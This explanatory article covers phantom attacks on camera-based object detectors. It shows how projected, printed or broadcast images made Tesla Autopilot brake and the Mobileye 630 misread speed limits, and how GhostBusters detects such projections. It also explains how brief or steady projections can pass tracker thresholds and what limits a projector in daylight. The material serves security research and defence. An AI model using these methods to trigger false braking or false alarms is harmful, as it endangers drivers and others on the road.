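# Projected, holographic and augmented-reality images that object recognition models take for real people and objects

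## How a camera and a detection model can report a person who is not there

On 21 November 2018, a large street screen in Ningbo, in eastern China, wrongly showed Dong Mingzhu, chairwoman of the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric, as a jaywalker. Li, in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, reported that the surveillance system had taken her face from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. The traffic police deleted the snapshot and announced an upgrade. Li described the upgrade as still to come, while Tang (2018) reported that it had already been made.

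Many surveillance systems use an object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Shops, car makers and drone operators all run such models on camera images. A camera records only the light that reaches it, and a good picture of a person can send it nearly the same light as a person would. Researchers call a recognisable picture, projected or shown on a screen, a phantom when a system treats it as the object itself. A false alarm is the alert or automatic reaction that follows when a system detects something that is not there. The Ningbo advertisement was printed, so it falls just outside this definition of a phantom, but the error has the same cause.

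A picture of vans may have had a similar effect on a Chinese motorway. The Autopian describes a video in which a Li L9, a large SUV, slows sharply from just under 50 mph as it passes under a billboard advertising vans. The owner blamed the automatic emergency braking, but the footage doesn't show what the system detected, so that explanation rests on the owner's word. Nobody meant to deceive the system in either case, but researchers have also produced such errors on purpose, for instance by projecting images of pedestrians in front of Tesla and Mobileye driver-assistance systems.

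### From light to alarm

A lens bends the light from each point of a scene towards one point on a sensor. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, each of which adds up the light that reaches it through a red, green or blue filter during the exposure. The result is a table of brightness values, with no entry for distance or for whether the light reflected off skin or ink or came straight from a lamp. The colour, sharpness or flicker may hold traces of the light's origin, but only as variations in these values.

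The detector turns this table into boxes. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists three outputs for each object: the coordinates of its box, its class and a confidence score. One current family of detectors is YOLO26, from Ultralytics. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five sizes of the model take between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, fast enough for every frame of a video. On COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they score 40.9 to 57.5 out of 100 for how well their boxes agree with labels that people drew. The paper gives no separate score for pictures of people.

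A detector also produces many low-confidence boxes that match no object, so whoever installs it picks a confidence threshold and discards every box that scores below it. *Moving Like a Human* (2026), a study of person tracking from the air, ran a detector over 4,200 frames with nobody in them. The detector produced 0.338 false detections per frame at a threshold of 0.3, 0.012 at 0.5, and none at 0.7.

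A strict threshold is less effective against false detections caused by pictures of people. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, sorted the errors that a detector called Faster R-CNN made on street scenes from 31 European cities, and found that depictions and reflections of people were among the main sources of false pedestrians. When they tightened the threshold until errors fell from 6 per image to 0.004, depictions and reflections made up a larger share of the errors that remained. A likely reason is that chance resemblances get low scores and drop out early, whereas a sharp poster of a person scores much as a real person does. Faster R-CNN is several generations older than YOLO26, so the proportions will have changed, but the same reason probably still applies.

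In video, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one object, and the system can require a detection to persist before accepting it. Frigate, open-source software for security cameras, uses a simple rule of this kind, which the *Filters* page of its manual describes. The software counts any detection below a minimum score as zero and takes the median of the object's scores so far, padding a short history with zeros to three values. It accepts the object once the median reaches a threshold. The manual's example settings for a person are 0.5 for the minimum and 0.7 for the threshold. This rule filters out flicker. A shape that scores 0.95 in one frame and then vanishes has the history 0, 0 and 0.95, so its median is 0 and Frigate rejects it. But a poster or a steady projection that scores 0.75 in every frame has the history 0, 0.75 and 0.75 after two frames, so its median is 0.75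 and Frigate accepts it.

Finally, a rule turns the tracked object into an alert. By default in Frigate's *Review*, every tracked person or car counts as an alert, wherever it appears in the picture, unless the owner restricts alerts to chosen zones. The system in Ningbo also matched the face to a name.

False detections and false alarms are different quantities, and research papers mostly report false detections. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) converts 0.64 false detections per frame into about 77 a minute for each drone, but notes that this rate is a poor guide to what an operator experiences until repeated detections are merged across frames. For example, 77 boxes around one bush may amount to a single alert. The study also found that a threshold that allowed one false detection per frame where the researchers calibrated it allowed up to 3.08 at new locations.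 *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) concludes more generally that tests on isolated frames cannot establish how robust a surveillance system is, because the system acts on evidence that builds up over time and often across several sensors.

### Why size in the image does not give size in the world

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole, through which light travels in straight lines to the sensor. Similar triangles then give the size of anything in the image:

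image height = focal length × object height / distance

A camera with a focal length of 4 millimetres forms an image 0.36 millimetres high of a person 1.8 metres tall who is 20 metres away (4 × 1.8 / 20). A figure 9 centimetres tall at 1 metre forms an image of the same height (4 × 0.09 / 1). If the sensor's pixels are 3 micrometres across, both images fill 120 rows, and they can match in every detail apart from a slight difference in focus. For a given focal length, image height depends only on the ratio of the figure's height to its distance, so no computation on a single image can recover the two separately without some outside knowledge of the scene.

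Frigate offers a common safeguard: its owner can reject boxes that are too large, too small or too wide for their height, which helps when the detector has labelled a large tree as a person. But the filter measures size in pixels or as a fraction of the frame, so a small figure close to the lens can appear as large as a distant adult.

Two cameras side by side provide some of the information that a single camera lacks, because a near object shifts more between their images than a far one. The shift equals focal length × camera spacing / distance. With the cameras 10 centimetres apart and the same lens and sensor as before, the small figure at 1 metre shifts by 133 pixels and the person at 20 metres by about 7, so the miniature is easy to distinguish from a real person. Two cameras are much less useful for detecting a life-size figure projected on a wall 20 metres away, which has the right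 height and distance but is flat. A real body is perhaps 30 centimetres deep, and at 20 metres that depth changes the shift by only a tenth of a pixel.

A picture lying flat on level ground can cover the same pixels as a standing person only if the camera is higher than the person's head. In the image from a camera at the height of a car's windscreen, say 1.5 metres, every point of a level road is below the horizon, but the head of a person 1.8 metres tall is above it. A security camera 3 metres up looks down on the head, so a match is possible in principle. For a person 10 metres away, the line of sight that grazes the top of the head reaches the ground 10 × 3 / (3 − 1.8) = 25 metres from the camera, so the drawing would have to stretch over 15 metres of ground. It would look far too long from anywhere else. A detector may well respond to a poorer match, but these constraints make an upright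 surface the easier screen.

### What the training labels leave out

A real person and a picture of one can look alike to a camera because of geometry, but differences often remain, such as the edge of a poster, the missing shadow or the glow of a screen. When a detector fails to use these differences, much of the reason is how it was trained.

People draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how much the model's boxes differ from the human-drawn ones. If every human shape in those images is a real person, a model that responds only to the shape reaches the same loss as one that also checks for a shadow or for depth. Adding the check would not reduce the loss, so the algorithm does not adjust the parameters to include it.

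Real street scenes contain posters and shop windows, so what a model learns about the people shown in them depends on how annotators label them. Several widely used datasets deliberately treat these images as neither people nor background. For *CityPersons* (2017), annotators searched each image for "fake humans", meaning people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections in mirrors or windows, and marked them as ignore regions. According to Braun and colleagues, training algorithms usually take no background examples from such regions, so the model is never trained to classify a poster as background. *WiderPerson* (2019) also kept fake humans separate from real ones, and has 13,433 ignore regions and 386,353 people. The rules of *MOTChallenge* (2020), a tracking benchmark, class reflections, drawings and photographs of people as ambiguous, and a tracker loses no points whether or not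 it reports them.

The motive for this is sensible, since a photograph of a person looks so much like a person that labeling it as background might teach a model to miss real people. Braun and colleagues took a different approach. They gave depictions and reflections their own class and counted detections of them as errors in the evaluation, reasoning that a vehicle should not react to them.

One of their experiments suggests that wrong labels on things that resemble people harm a detector more than wrong labels at random places. They added false "pedestrian" boxes to the training set and measured the miss rate, the share of real pedestrians that the detector overlooks, averaged over a range of false-detection rates. Boxes at random places, numbering a fifth of the real ones, left the miss rate at 9.4 per cent. Half as many boxes, placed on regions that an early-stage detector had wrongly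 scored highest as pedestrians, raised it to 12.7 per cent. Correct labels on look-alikes would probably also have an effect, though this experiment did not test that.

### What people call a hologram

Strictly, a hologram is a pattern that diffracts light to rebuild an image, but people commonly use the word for almost any image that seems to float in space. Whether someone else's camera can record such an image depends on the technique used to make it.

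| Technique | Where the image comes from | Can an outside camera record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on a surface | A projector lights a wall, a road, gauze or mist, which scatters the light | Yes, from most places with a view of the surface |
| Pepper's ghost | A tilted sheet of glass reflects a bright figure or screen out of the audience's sight | Yes, but only from the angles that the reflection reaches |
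| Rotating LED display | A spinning bar of lights draws the image strip by strip | Yes, though a short exposure catches only part of it |
| Diffraction hologram | A very fine pattern redirects light so as to rebuild the image | Yes, from within the angles to which the pattern sends light |
| Headset image | A small display in the glasses sends light into the wearer's eyes | No, apart from stray light |

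Outside a few very small laboratory displays, none of these produces a figure in empty air. In a clear room, a projector's light reaches a camera at the side only if something in the light's path scatters it. A figure that appears to float in a camera's view therefore normally has a piece of glass, a gauze, a spinning bar or some other optical surface on the same line of sight, and a guard who walks up to the figure will find that object.

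The techniques also differ in how far away the image appears. A projected figure appears at the distance of its screen. With Pepper's ghost, the figure appears as far behind the glass as the hidden original is in front of it, and a pair of cameras would measure the distance to that apparent position rather than to the glass.

Rotating displays work because the eye is too slow to see the arms move. For example, a bar with two arms that turns 15 times a second draws the whole disc in half a turn, or a thirtieth of a second. A camera with an exposure of that length records a complete figure. At an exposure of one thousandth of a second, which is ordinary in daylight, each arm sweeps only 5.4 degrees, and the frame holds about 3 per cent of the image. A camera filming the same display could therefore send a detector an image of a person at dusk but only a thin streak of light at noon.

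An augmented-reality figure in a headset or on a phone screen appears only on that display, so a security camera on the street cannot record it. In spatial augmented reality, a projector casts the virtual content onto real surfaces, where any camera can record it.

### Recognisable pictures and adversarial patterns

Everything so far concerns pictures that a human observer would also recognise. A second line of research works with adversarial patterns, which somebody computes to make a model give a wrong answer, whether or not they look like anything to a person. Wang and colleagues state the basic problem as a search for a small change that alters the output. In one line:

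minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

In this formula, x is the original image, f is the model and δ is the change, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. The expression ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = 0 it counts the pixels that differ, with p = 2 it is the ordinary geometric length of δ, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value. The cap ε keeps the change small enough for a person to overlook. To make the model report a person who is not there, an attacker would replace the condition f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) with the requirement that the output contain a "person" box at a chosen place.

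In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate how to change each pixel to move the output towards the intended error. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and either sends the model many trial images and observes the outputs, or computes the pattern on another model and hopes it also works on the target. Wang and colleagues stress that a pattern that works as a digital file may fail as a physical object, because printing shifts its colours, and lighting and viewpoint distort it further.

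The photograph on the Ningbo bus involved no calculated δ. It also required no knowledge of the model, because any detector that responds to the look of a person might mistake it for one. People notice such a photograph too, whereas an adversarial pattern can be meaningless to a guard who looks straight at it. But an adversarial pattern depends on the particular models for which somebody computed it. Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. For example, a calculated texture may still fool a detector that has learned to reject posters.

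### Creation, alteration and hiding

Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. A creation attack makes a system report an object that does not exist. An alteration attack makes it give a real object the wrong class, as when stray light on a stop sign makes the model classify it as a speed limit sign. A hiding attack makes it miss a real object.

The distinction between a misclassified object and an image of something absent also applies to accidents, and it determines which safeguard can help. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, describes a false alarm about four teenagers waiting for a ride home outside their Baltimore high school. A sensor that checks for a solid object would have confirmed that detection, because the bag was real and the system had only misclassified it. The same sensor would help with an image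 of a pedestrian projected on a road, because no solid pedestrian is there.

Dela Cruz and colleagues distinguish between attacks on surveillance that hide a target, those that create false positives or "ghost objects", and those that confuse the identities a tracker keeps. Hiding a target suppresses an alarm, while ghost objects can flood a system or distract its operators. Most of the work they review is about evading detection with clothes and patches that a person wears. Those results transfer poorly to false figures, because a person who is hiding has to defeat the detector in nearly every frame, from every side, while walking, whereas a false figure can stand still at a convenient angle. The false figure also has to satisfy the tracker's rule only once, which takes two good frames under Frigate's example settings.

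### How daylight limits a projector

A projector can only add light, so the darkest part of a projected figure is as bright as the surface was without the projection. The figure's contrast therefore depends on the surrounding light. Wang and colleagues note this weakness of optical attacks in general terms.

Lumens measure a projector's total light output, and lux measures the lumens that land on each square metre. A 3,000-lumen projector that fills 2 square metres, enough for a life-size standing figure, adds 1,500 lux. Contrast is the total light on the brightest part of the image divided by the light on a part that the projector leaves dark. The wall's colour does not affect the contrast, because the wall reflects projected and ambient light equally. The contrast is (500 + 1,500) / 500, or 4 to 1, under 500 lux of room light, but only (40,000 + 1,500) / 40,000, or about 1.04 to 1, under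 40,000 lux of sun.

If a camera responds in proportion to the light and records 256 brightness levels, a background at level 128 would rise to 133 in the brightest part of the figure. A sensor can register a difference of five levels, but it is doubtful that a detector would find a person in it, since the texture of an ordinary wall may vary by more. Doubling the figure's height and width spreads the same light over four times the area, which leaves 375 lux and cuts the contrast in the room to 1.75 to 1.

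A printed picture keeps the same contrast in any light because it works by reflection. If the paper reflects 80 per cent of the light and the ink 5 per cent, the contrast is 16 to 1 in both a dim corridor and full sun, so a picture on a bus or billboard can cause an error at midday. A projector can produce higher contrast than print after dark. On a street with 10 lux of lamplight, a projector that adds 1,500 lux gives a contrast of 151 to 1.

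## Projected pedestrians and road signs tested on Tesla and Mobileye systems

The best-known experiments with projected figures come from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, where Ben Nassi and colleagues tested two commercial driver-assistance products. The Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that an owner adds to a car, warns the driver but cannot steer or brake. Autopilot, in the Tesla Model X, steers and brakes while the driver supervises. The group released a first version of its Tesla results in January 2020, presented a paper at the computer-security conference ACM CCS that November, and published an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2023.

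The magazine article *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023) uses the word "phantom" only for flat images used to deceive a semi-autonomous car. In a phantom attack, the attacker shows such an image and the system reacts by warning the driver or, if it controls the car, by braking suddenly. In a split-second phantom attack, the image appears so briefly that a driver is unlikely to notice it. The article defines this as a few milliseconds, which is an exaggeration, since the shortest image in the Tesla tests lasted about 41 milliseconds and the Mobileye device did not react to anything shorter than 100 milliseconds.

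### A false speed limit on the Mobileye display

The group began with road signs in *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel et al., 2019). They drove a Renault Captur with the Mobileye device at about 25 km/h towards a white screen showing a projected speed limit sign, and changed one property of the sign at a time. The device missed signs less than 16 centimetres across and read larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. Colour made no difference, and even a black-and-white sign worked, but the device rejected speed limits shown inside a triangle, a star, an arrow and four other outlines. The researchers also made 20 drives for every hour of the day. The false sign could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night.

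The researchers projected 21 speed limits, most of them values that no real sign carries. The device gave no reading for 15 of them, and of the other six it read only the 5 km/h sign as projected. It displayed 69 as 60 and 180 as 110, so it was apparently matching some odd images to limits it could already recognize. The device therefore had some protection against implausible numbers, but little against a plausible number in the right outline. The researchers' conclusion that signs with invented limits are effective at misleading the device goes further than these data.

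In the outdoor test, a drone carrying a projector cast an image of a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a city street with a 30 km/h limit. The Mobileye display showed the driver a limit of 90 km/h, as Nassi, Nassi and colleagues report in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*.

The Mobileye results concern only road signs. According to *MobilBye*, the device's pedestrian warning works only in daylight, when a projected figure has little contrast, so a projector is a poor way to trigger it. Printed images don't have this problem. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), the test car followed another car carrying a printed lottery advertisement around a closed parking lot. The advertisement already contained a 50, and the researchers changed a 35 to 30 because the Mobileye 630 doesn't recognise 35 km/h signs. The device took the printed numbers for real speed limits.

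### A pedestrian projected on a road

The researchers ran the pedestrian test on a road that the local authorities had allowed them to close. They projected a human figure onto the road surface and drove a Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed an obstacle ahead, and the car braked to 14 mph.

The 2023 article reports only this outcome and does not say how many times the drive was repeated, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often. Press accounts have sometimes made the result sound more dramatic. Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a copy of a WIRED article on the website of the university's security researchers, says the Tesla stopped for the pedestrian, whereas the group itself reported a slowdown of 4 mph.

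The result is still a little surprising, because a picture on a level road cannot match an adult who is taller than the car's camera. Nassi explained in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* that the group had distorted the figure to look upright to the car's camera and brightened it because a road reflects light poorly. At best, the distorted image matched a person shorter than the camera's height, such as a child, but Autopilot braked for it.

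The same car also followed projected lane markings. It crossed a yellow line towards the oncoming lane, according to the group's first web page, which Paganini (2020) reproduced in *Phantom of the ADAS*. The driver then braked and took over. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article copied by Cyber@BGU, argues that the Tesla mostly responded reasonably to deliberate attempts to confuse it, and that the driver's intervention was exactly what should happen with a system that requires supervision.

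The researchers argue that an attacker could use a drone and leave no evidence at the scene, but they used one only against the Mobileye device. Flight regulations prevented them from flying a drone near the road in the Tesla test, so an assistant held the projector.

### How long the image has to last

To find out how briefly an image could appear and still be detected, the group put a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected 24 videos of a stop sign at 24 frames per second. The first video showed the sign for one frame in every second, the next for two consecutive frames, and so on up to a full second. In each video, the sign appeared one frame later each second, because in real traffic it could appear at any moment. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, which is ten frames.

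This design gives the longer durations fewer trials. A one-frame sign has 24 possible starting positions within a second, a ten-frame sign has 15, and a 24-frame sign has one. If the researchers played each video once, a perfect score at ten frames is 15 detections out of 15. A system with a true detection rate of 82 per cent would get that score about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). But the videos from ten frames upwards contain 120 presentations in total, so the overall finding is well supported, at least for this car and screen.

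*Demo*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes how the group then hid the stop sign in an advertisement. A 42-inch television, used in place of a billboard, stood in the middle of a closed campus road and played a McDonald's commercial with the sign in the upper left corner of nine consecutive frames. Autopilot, now running on Tesla's newer HW 3 on-board hardware, identified the sign and stopped the car in the road.

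The dashboard display supports the researchers' explanation that the sign caused the stop. However, a television in the middle of a road is also a solid obstacle, and neither *Demo* nor the 2023 article reports driving towards the same screen while it played the original commercial. That test could have ruled out the screen itself as a cause. The 500-millisecond duration stated in *Demo* is also slightly odd, because nine frames last that long only at 18 frames per second. At the 24 frames per second of the earlier videos, they would last 375 milliseconds, which is shorter than the duration at which detection became certain.

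Several accounts give a shorter figure, 125 milliseconds. On the project page for *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues state in a headline that a 125-millisecond stop sign in an advertisement made a Tesla stop. This contradicts their own papers. The WIRED article gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device, and Moiseev (2021), in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, assigns the figures the same way, following a conference talk by the researchers. The headline probably gives Mobileye's figure for the Tesla by mistake. The first web page also used 125 milliseconds for two example clips, an advertisement and a drone projection, without naming the system they were meant to fool.

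| Duration | System | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Mobileye 630 PRO | The shortest projected speed limit sign that worked in the 2019 tests |
| 125 ms | Mobileye 630 PRO | The threshold reported from the later tests |
| 416 ms | Tesla Model X | The duration above which the car detected every projected stop sign |
| 500 ms | Tesla Model X, HW 3 | The stated length of the stop sign in the advertisement |

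### Why the radar did not overrule the camera

The Model X had a forward radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances by timing the echo of a sound pulse. A projected figure does not reflect radar or sound as a body would, yet the car braked. Nassi and colleagues think this is "probably the result of" a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an obstacle that only the camera detects. They inferred this policy from the car's behaviour, and none of Tesla's published replies confirms it.

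Other explanations fit the same behaviour. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres, so they cannot confirm or rule out a figure farther ahead. Radar reflects strongly off metal but weakly off a human body, so a missing echo is poor evidence that the road is empty. Tesla's engineers may have given radar little weight for pedestrians without setting a general rule in favour of the camera.

Radar cannot read a sign or find a painted line, so the camera and radar may not have disagreed about signs and lanes. In the stop-sign test, which *Demo* presents as a disagreement that the car settled in the camera's favour, the television was a solid object and could have returned a radar echo much as a real sign would. The projected pedestrian is better evidence for the group's explanation, as is a projected car that the same Tesla also treated as real.

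A simple calculation shows why a careful engineer might choose to brake even when the radar finds nothing. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is really there, M the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and N the cost of braking for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

If M is 1,000 times N, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 pedestrians the camera reports are real, and that the radar misses a fifth of real pedestrians but never reports one who isn't there. When the radar finds nothing, the odds that the pedestrian is real fall from 99 to 1 to about 20 to 1 (99 × 0.2), which still leaves a 95 per cent chance that somebody is in the road. A system that required radar confirmation would ignore the phantom, but also a fifth of the real people its camera had found. Nassi likewise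 told WIRED that a car that ignores whatever its other sensors fail to confirm will probably have some accidents.

Slowing from 18 to 14 mph on an empty road harms nobody, but a needless hard stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Cars also brake needlessly when there is no attacker. WardsAuto's *Countering the phantom braking phenomenon* lists low streetlights, manhole covers and other vehicles among the causes. The US road-safety regulator investigated the Nissan Rogue after drivers reported such errors, and EasyMile, a maker of autonomous shuttles, had to suspend operations because of them.

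An engineer can reduce false alarms by making the system wait for more frames, but at 60 km/h the car travels about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and almost 7 metres in 400 milliseconds. Waiting one second would filter out the half-second stop sign in the advertisement, but the car would travel nearly 17 metres in that time. The wait would not filter out a projected pedestrian who stays in view.

Signs allow another check because they stay in one place. *MobilBye* suggests comparing each detected sign with an online database, or printing a digitally signed code on real signs, but acknowledges that an attacker who falsified the car's GPS position could undermine both. No database records where pedestrians are standing, so to check whether a person is real, a car needs either a better reading of the camera image, which the group attempted with a model called GhostBusters, or a sensor that measures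 shape and distance more reliably than the Tesla's radar did.

### What Mobileye and Tesla replied

The researchers informed both companies in a series of emails between May and October 2019. Mobileye did not accept that there was a fault. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes a conference call in which Mobileye executives said that "spoofing" should refer only to inputs that a human would not recognise as an attack. In their view, the camera had detected an image of a street sign and correctly accepted it. They also said that this level of image recognition would be sufficient in semi-autonomous vehicles, where conflicting information such as GPS data would limit the effect of a false sign.

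Threatpost later quoted a blunter reply that the researchers attributed to Mobileye: "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw". The wording closely matches Ars Technica's own summary of the call, so it probably came from Ars Technica's journalist rather than from Mobileye.

Tesla objected to the way the researchers had prepared the car. An early stop-sign demonstration had used an experimental recognition feature and a changed configuration, and Tesla declined to comment on a manually modified car. The researchers left that demonstration out of their first paper. They told Threatpost that they had not influenced the behaviour that made the car brake for the pedestrian or steer towards the oncoming lane. It is less clear whether Tesla's objection applies to the later test with the advertisement, which used newer hardware.

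In October 2020 Tesla sent the researchers a more general answer, saying that Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people do not use it that way. In a 2019 survey cited by Ars Technica, nearly half of the drivers polled thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. An attentive driver can correct a car that drifts towards a false lane, as happened in the group's video, but has little chance to prevent a sudden stop.

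### Newer cars and newer tests

The Tesla results come from one model, on closed roads and, in the pedestrian test, at low speed. In early 2020 the researchers knew of no such attack outside an experiment. Tesla's sensors have also changed since then. In May 2021 Tesla announced that its new cars would not have radar, despite warnings from some engineers that rain or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. WhichCar's *Tesla: Musk overruled engineers on removing safety tech* reports that Tesla then gradually disabled the radar in existing cars and removed the ultrasonic sensors in October 2022.

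Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that a system with cameras alone is safer because it receives fewer confusing signals. Electrek quotes a reply from the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, who says that combining two sensors gives a better estimate than either gives alone, so the issue is not a binary disagreement between them. In the calculation above, the lack of a radar detection lowers the probability of a pedestrian without ruling one out. In a Tesla with neither radar nor ultrasonic sensors, the evidence against a projected pedestrian has to come from the camera images. As the car moves, for example, a flat figure on the road shifts between frames differently from a standing body. The 2020 experiments cannot show how well Tesla's current software uses such differences, so they are weak evidence either way about how a new car would react.

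Some recent tests used production cars, but they concern signs. UC Irvine (2025) describes the first large-scale evaluation of traffic sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands, which used three representative AI attack designs. Its researchers warned that such attacks can make cars ignore road signs or brake unexpectedly. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reported in November on a study in which Tesla's most advanced driving software misidentified road signs. A current Tesla can evidently still misread signs, although misreading a real sign is a different error from accepting a picture of one.

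Other researchers have used test platforms and simulators. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a projector that casts false lane lines in front of an experimental vehicle five seconds into each run. In *Synthesizing and Deploying 2D Image Spoofing Attacks Against Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Bhupathiraju and colleagues present a way to generate simulated and physical test images for cars that depend on a single camera, which should make defences easier to compare.

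*PHANTOM* (2025) describes the attack most similar to the pedestrian on the road. It uses anamorphic images, which are stretched to look right from one viewpoint, here that of an approaching car. In the CARLA driving simulator, at 20 to 50 mph, the images' success rate peaked at a distance of about 6 to 8 metres, depending on the detector and the conditions. The paper considers this short distance dangerous because it leaves the car no room to manoeuvre safely. But the success rate measures how often the detector was wrong in individual frames, not how a car reacted. At 50 mph a car covers 8 metres in 0.36 seconds, less than the 0.42 seconds that the Tesla of 2020 needed to detect a projected stop sign every time. A car that waits for several consistent frames might therefore drive over the image before reacting.

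## GhostBusters, a model that tells projections from real objects

Nassi and colleagues, who made a Tesla brake for a projected pedestrian, also built GhostBusters, a defence that needs no sensor besides the camera. After the object detector finds something, GhostBusters examines that part of the image and estimates whether the object is real or a projection. The car's software can use that estimate when choosing how the car reacts. The researchers report that GhostBusters recognised 99.4 per cent of the projections in their test without rejecting any real object. The test used only road signs, filmed at night from a moving car, so the result is much weaker evidence of how well the model would recognise a projected person in front of a security camera.

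### How GhostBusters examines a sign

The researchers compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects and identified seven properties that can expose a projection: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. For each of the last four, they built a small convolutional neural network, a model that passes an image through successive layers of learned filters. A patent application on the same system, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), describes each network's input.

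| Network | What it receives | What can expose a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out | A place where no sign would stand, such as the middle of the road |
| Surface | The sign alone, in full colour | Bricks or leaves that show through |
| Light | The sign alone, with each pixel reduced to the highest of its red, green and blue values | Brightness unlike that of a painted sign |
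| Depth | A map of how the sign and its surroundings shifted since the previous frame | A sign that shifts together with the wall around it |

The depth network can work with a single camera because the car is moving. An optical-flow algorithm compares two consecutive frames and estimates how far, and in which direction, each pixel has shifted. It then draws the shifts as a picture, in which colour stands for direction and brightness for size. If the camera moves straight ahead by d metres between frames, a stationary point at distance Z that appears x pixels from the centre of the image shifts by

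shift = x × d / (Z − d)

At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, d is 0.46 metres. A real sign 20 metres away and 300 pixels from the centre shifts by about 7 pixels, while a wall 20 metres behind it shifts by 3.5 pixels at the same place in the image. If a projector casts the sign onto that wall, the sign and the wall both shift by 3.5 pixels.

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It receives the activations of an inner layer from each of the other four networks. These are the intermediate numbers from which each network computes its yes-or-no answer, and the combiner uses them because they hold more information than the answer.

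The researchers call this arrangement a committee of experts. They chose it over a single network trained on the cropped sign because they expected such a network to depend too heavily on whichever cue was most obvious in the training images, probably brightness. That network might then accept a projection on bricks that happened to have the right brightness, and an attacker would only have to imitate that one property.

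### What the tests measured

The researchers drove around a city at night with a dashboard camera to film real signs, then filmed projections of 40 types of sign on nine surfaces. An existing sign detector cropped the signs from both sets of video, which gave 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. For the context network, they used another 20,658 street images with the centre blanked out, only some of which had contained a sign there.

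The videos of real signs were filmed on drives through the city and those of phantoms in one area of it, so a network could have learned to recognise the place. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested on some surfaces that did not appear in training. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so if some were used for training and others for testing, the test was easier than a drive through a new city would be.

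A false positive here is a real sign that GhostBusters takes for a phantom, and the car might then ignore it. The researchers thought that even a low rate of such errors could make the system impractical, so they set the decision threshold at a level that produced none on the test images. The rate of zero therefore follows from their choice of threshold, and the measured result is that 99.4 per cent of the phantoms still scored above it. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand and all 5,108 images had shown real signs, finding no errors would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,700 (3 / 5,108, a common approximation for 95 per cent confidence).

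A car needs a far lower rate before it can safely ignore a pedestrian. Take the earlier example, in which failing to brake costs 1,000 times as much as braking for nothing and 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera reports are real. The check would have to move the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of a real person to less than 1 to 1,000. If it flags 99.4 per cent of phantoms and a share r of real people, it has to satisfy

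99 × r / 0.994 < 1 / 1,000

It can therefore flag at most about one real person in 100,000. To demonstrate this rate, the researchers would need to test it on roughly 300,000 independent images of real people without an error.

The patent application also reports how well other combinations of networks performed, again with the threshold set so that no real sign in the test was rejected:

| Networks in use | Phantoms recognised |
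|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context and light | 22.1% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| A single network trained on the same task | 90.6% |

Adding a network does not always help. The surface network recognised 79.6 per cent of the phantoms alone, but none when combined with the light network. The strict threshold is the likely reason, since one real sign with a very high phantom score can push the threshold above the score of every phantom. Each figure therefore depends heavily on the real sign with the highest phantom score, and a difference as small as 99.3 versus 99.4 per cent means little. The light network alone recognised less than a fifth of the phantoms, so it is doubtful that a single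 network would have relied mainly on brightness.

The researchers also published a figure of 97.6 per cent for the single network at zero false positives. They do not explain why this differs from 90.6 per cent, but the higher figure may come from a looser threshold. The committee did better in either case, missing 0.6 per cent of the phantoms, compared with 2.4 or 9.4 per cent for the single network.

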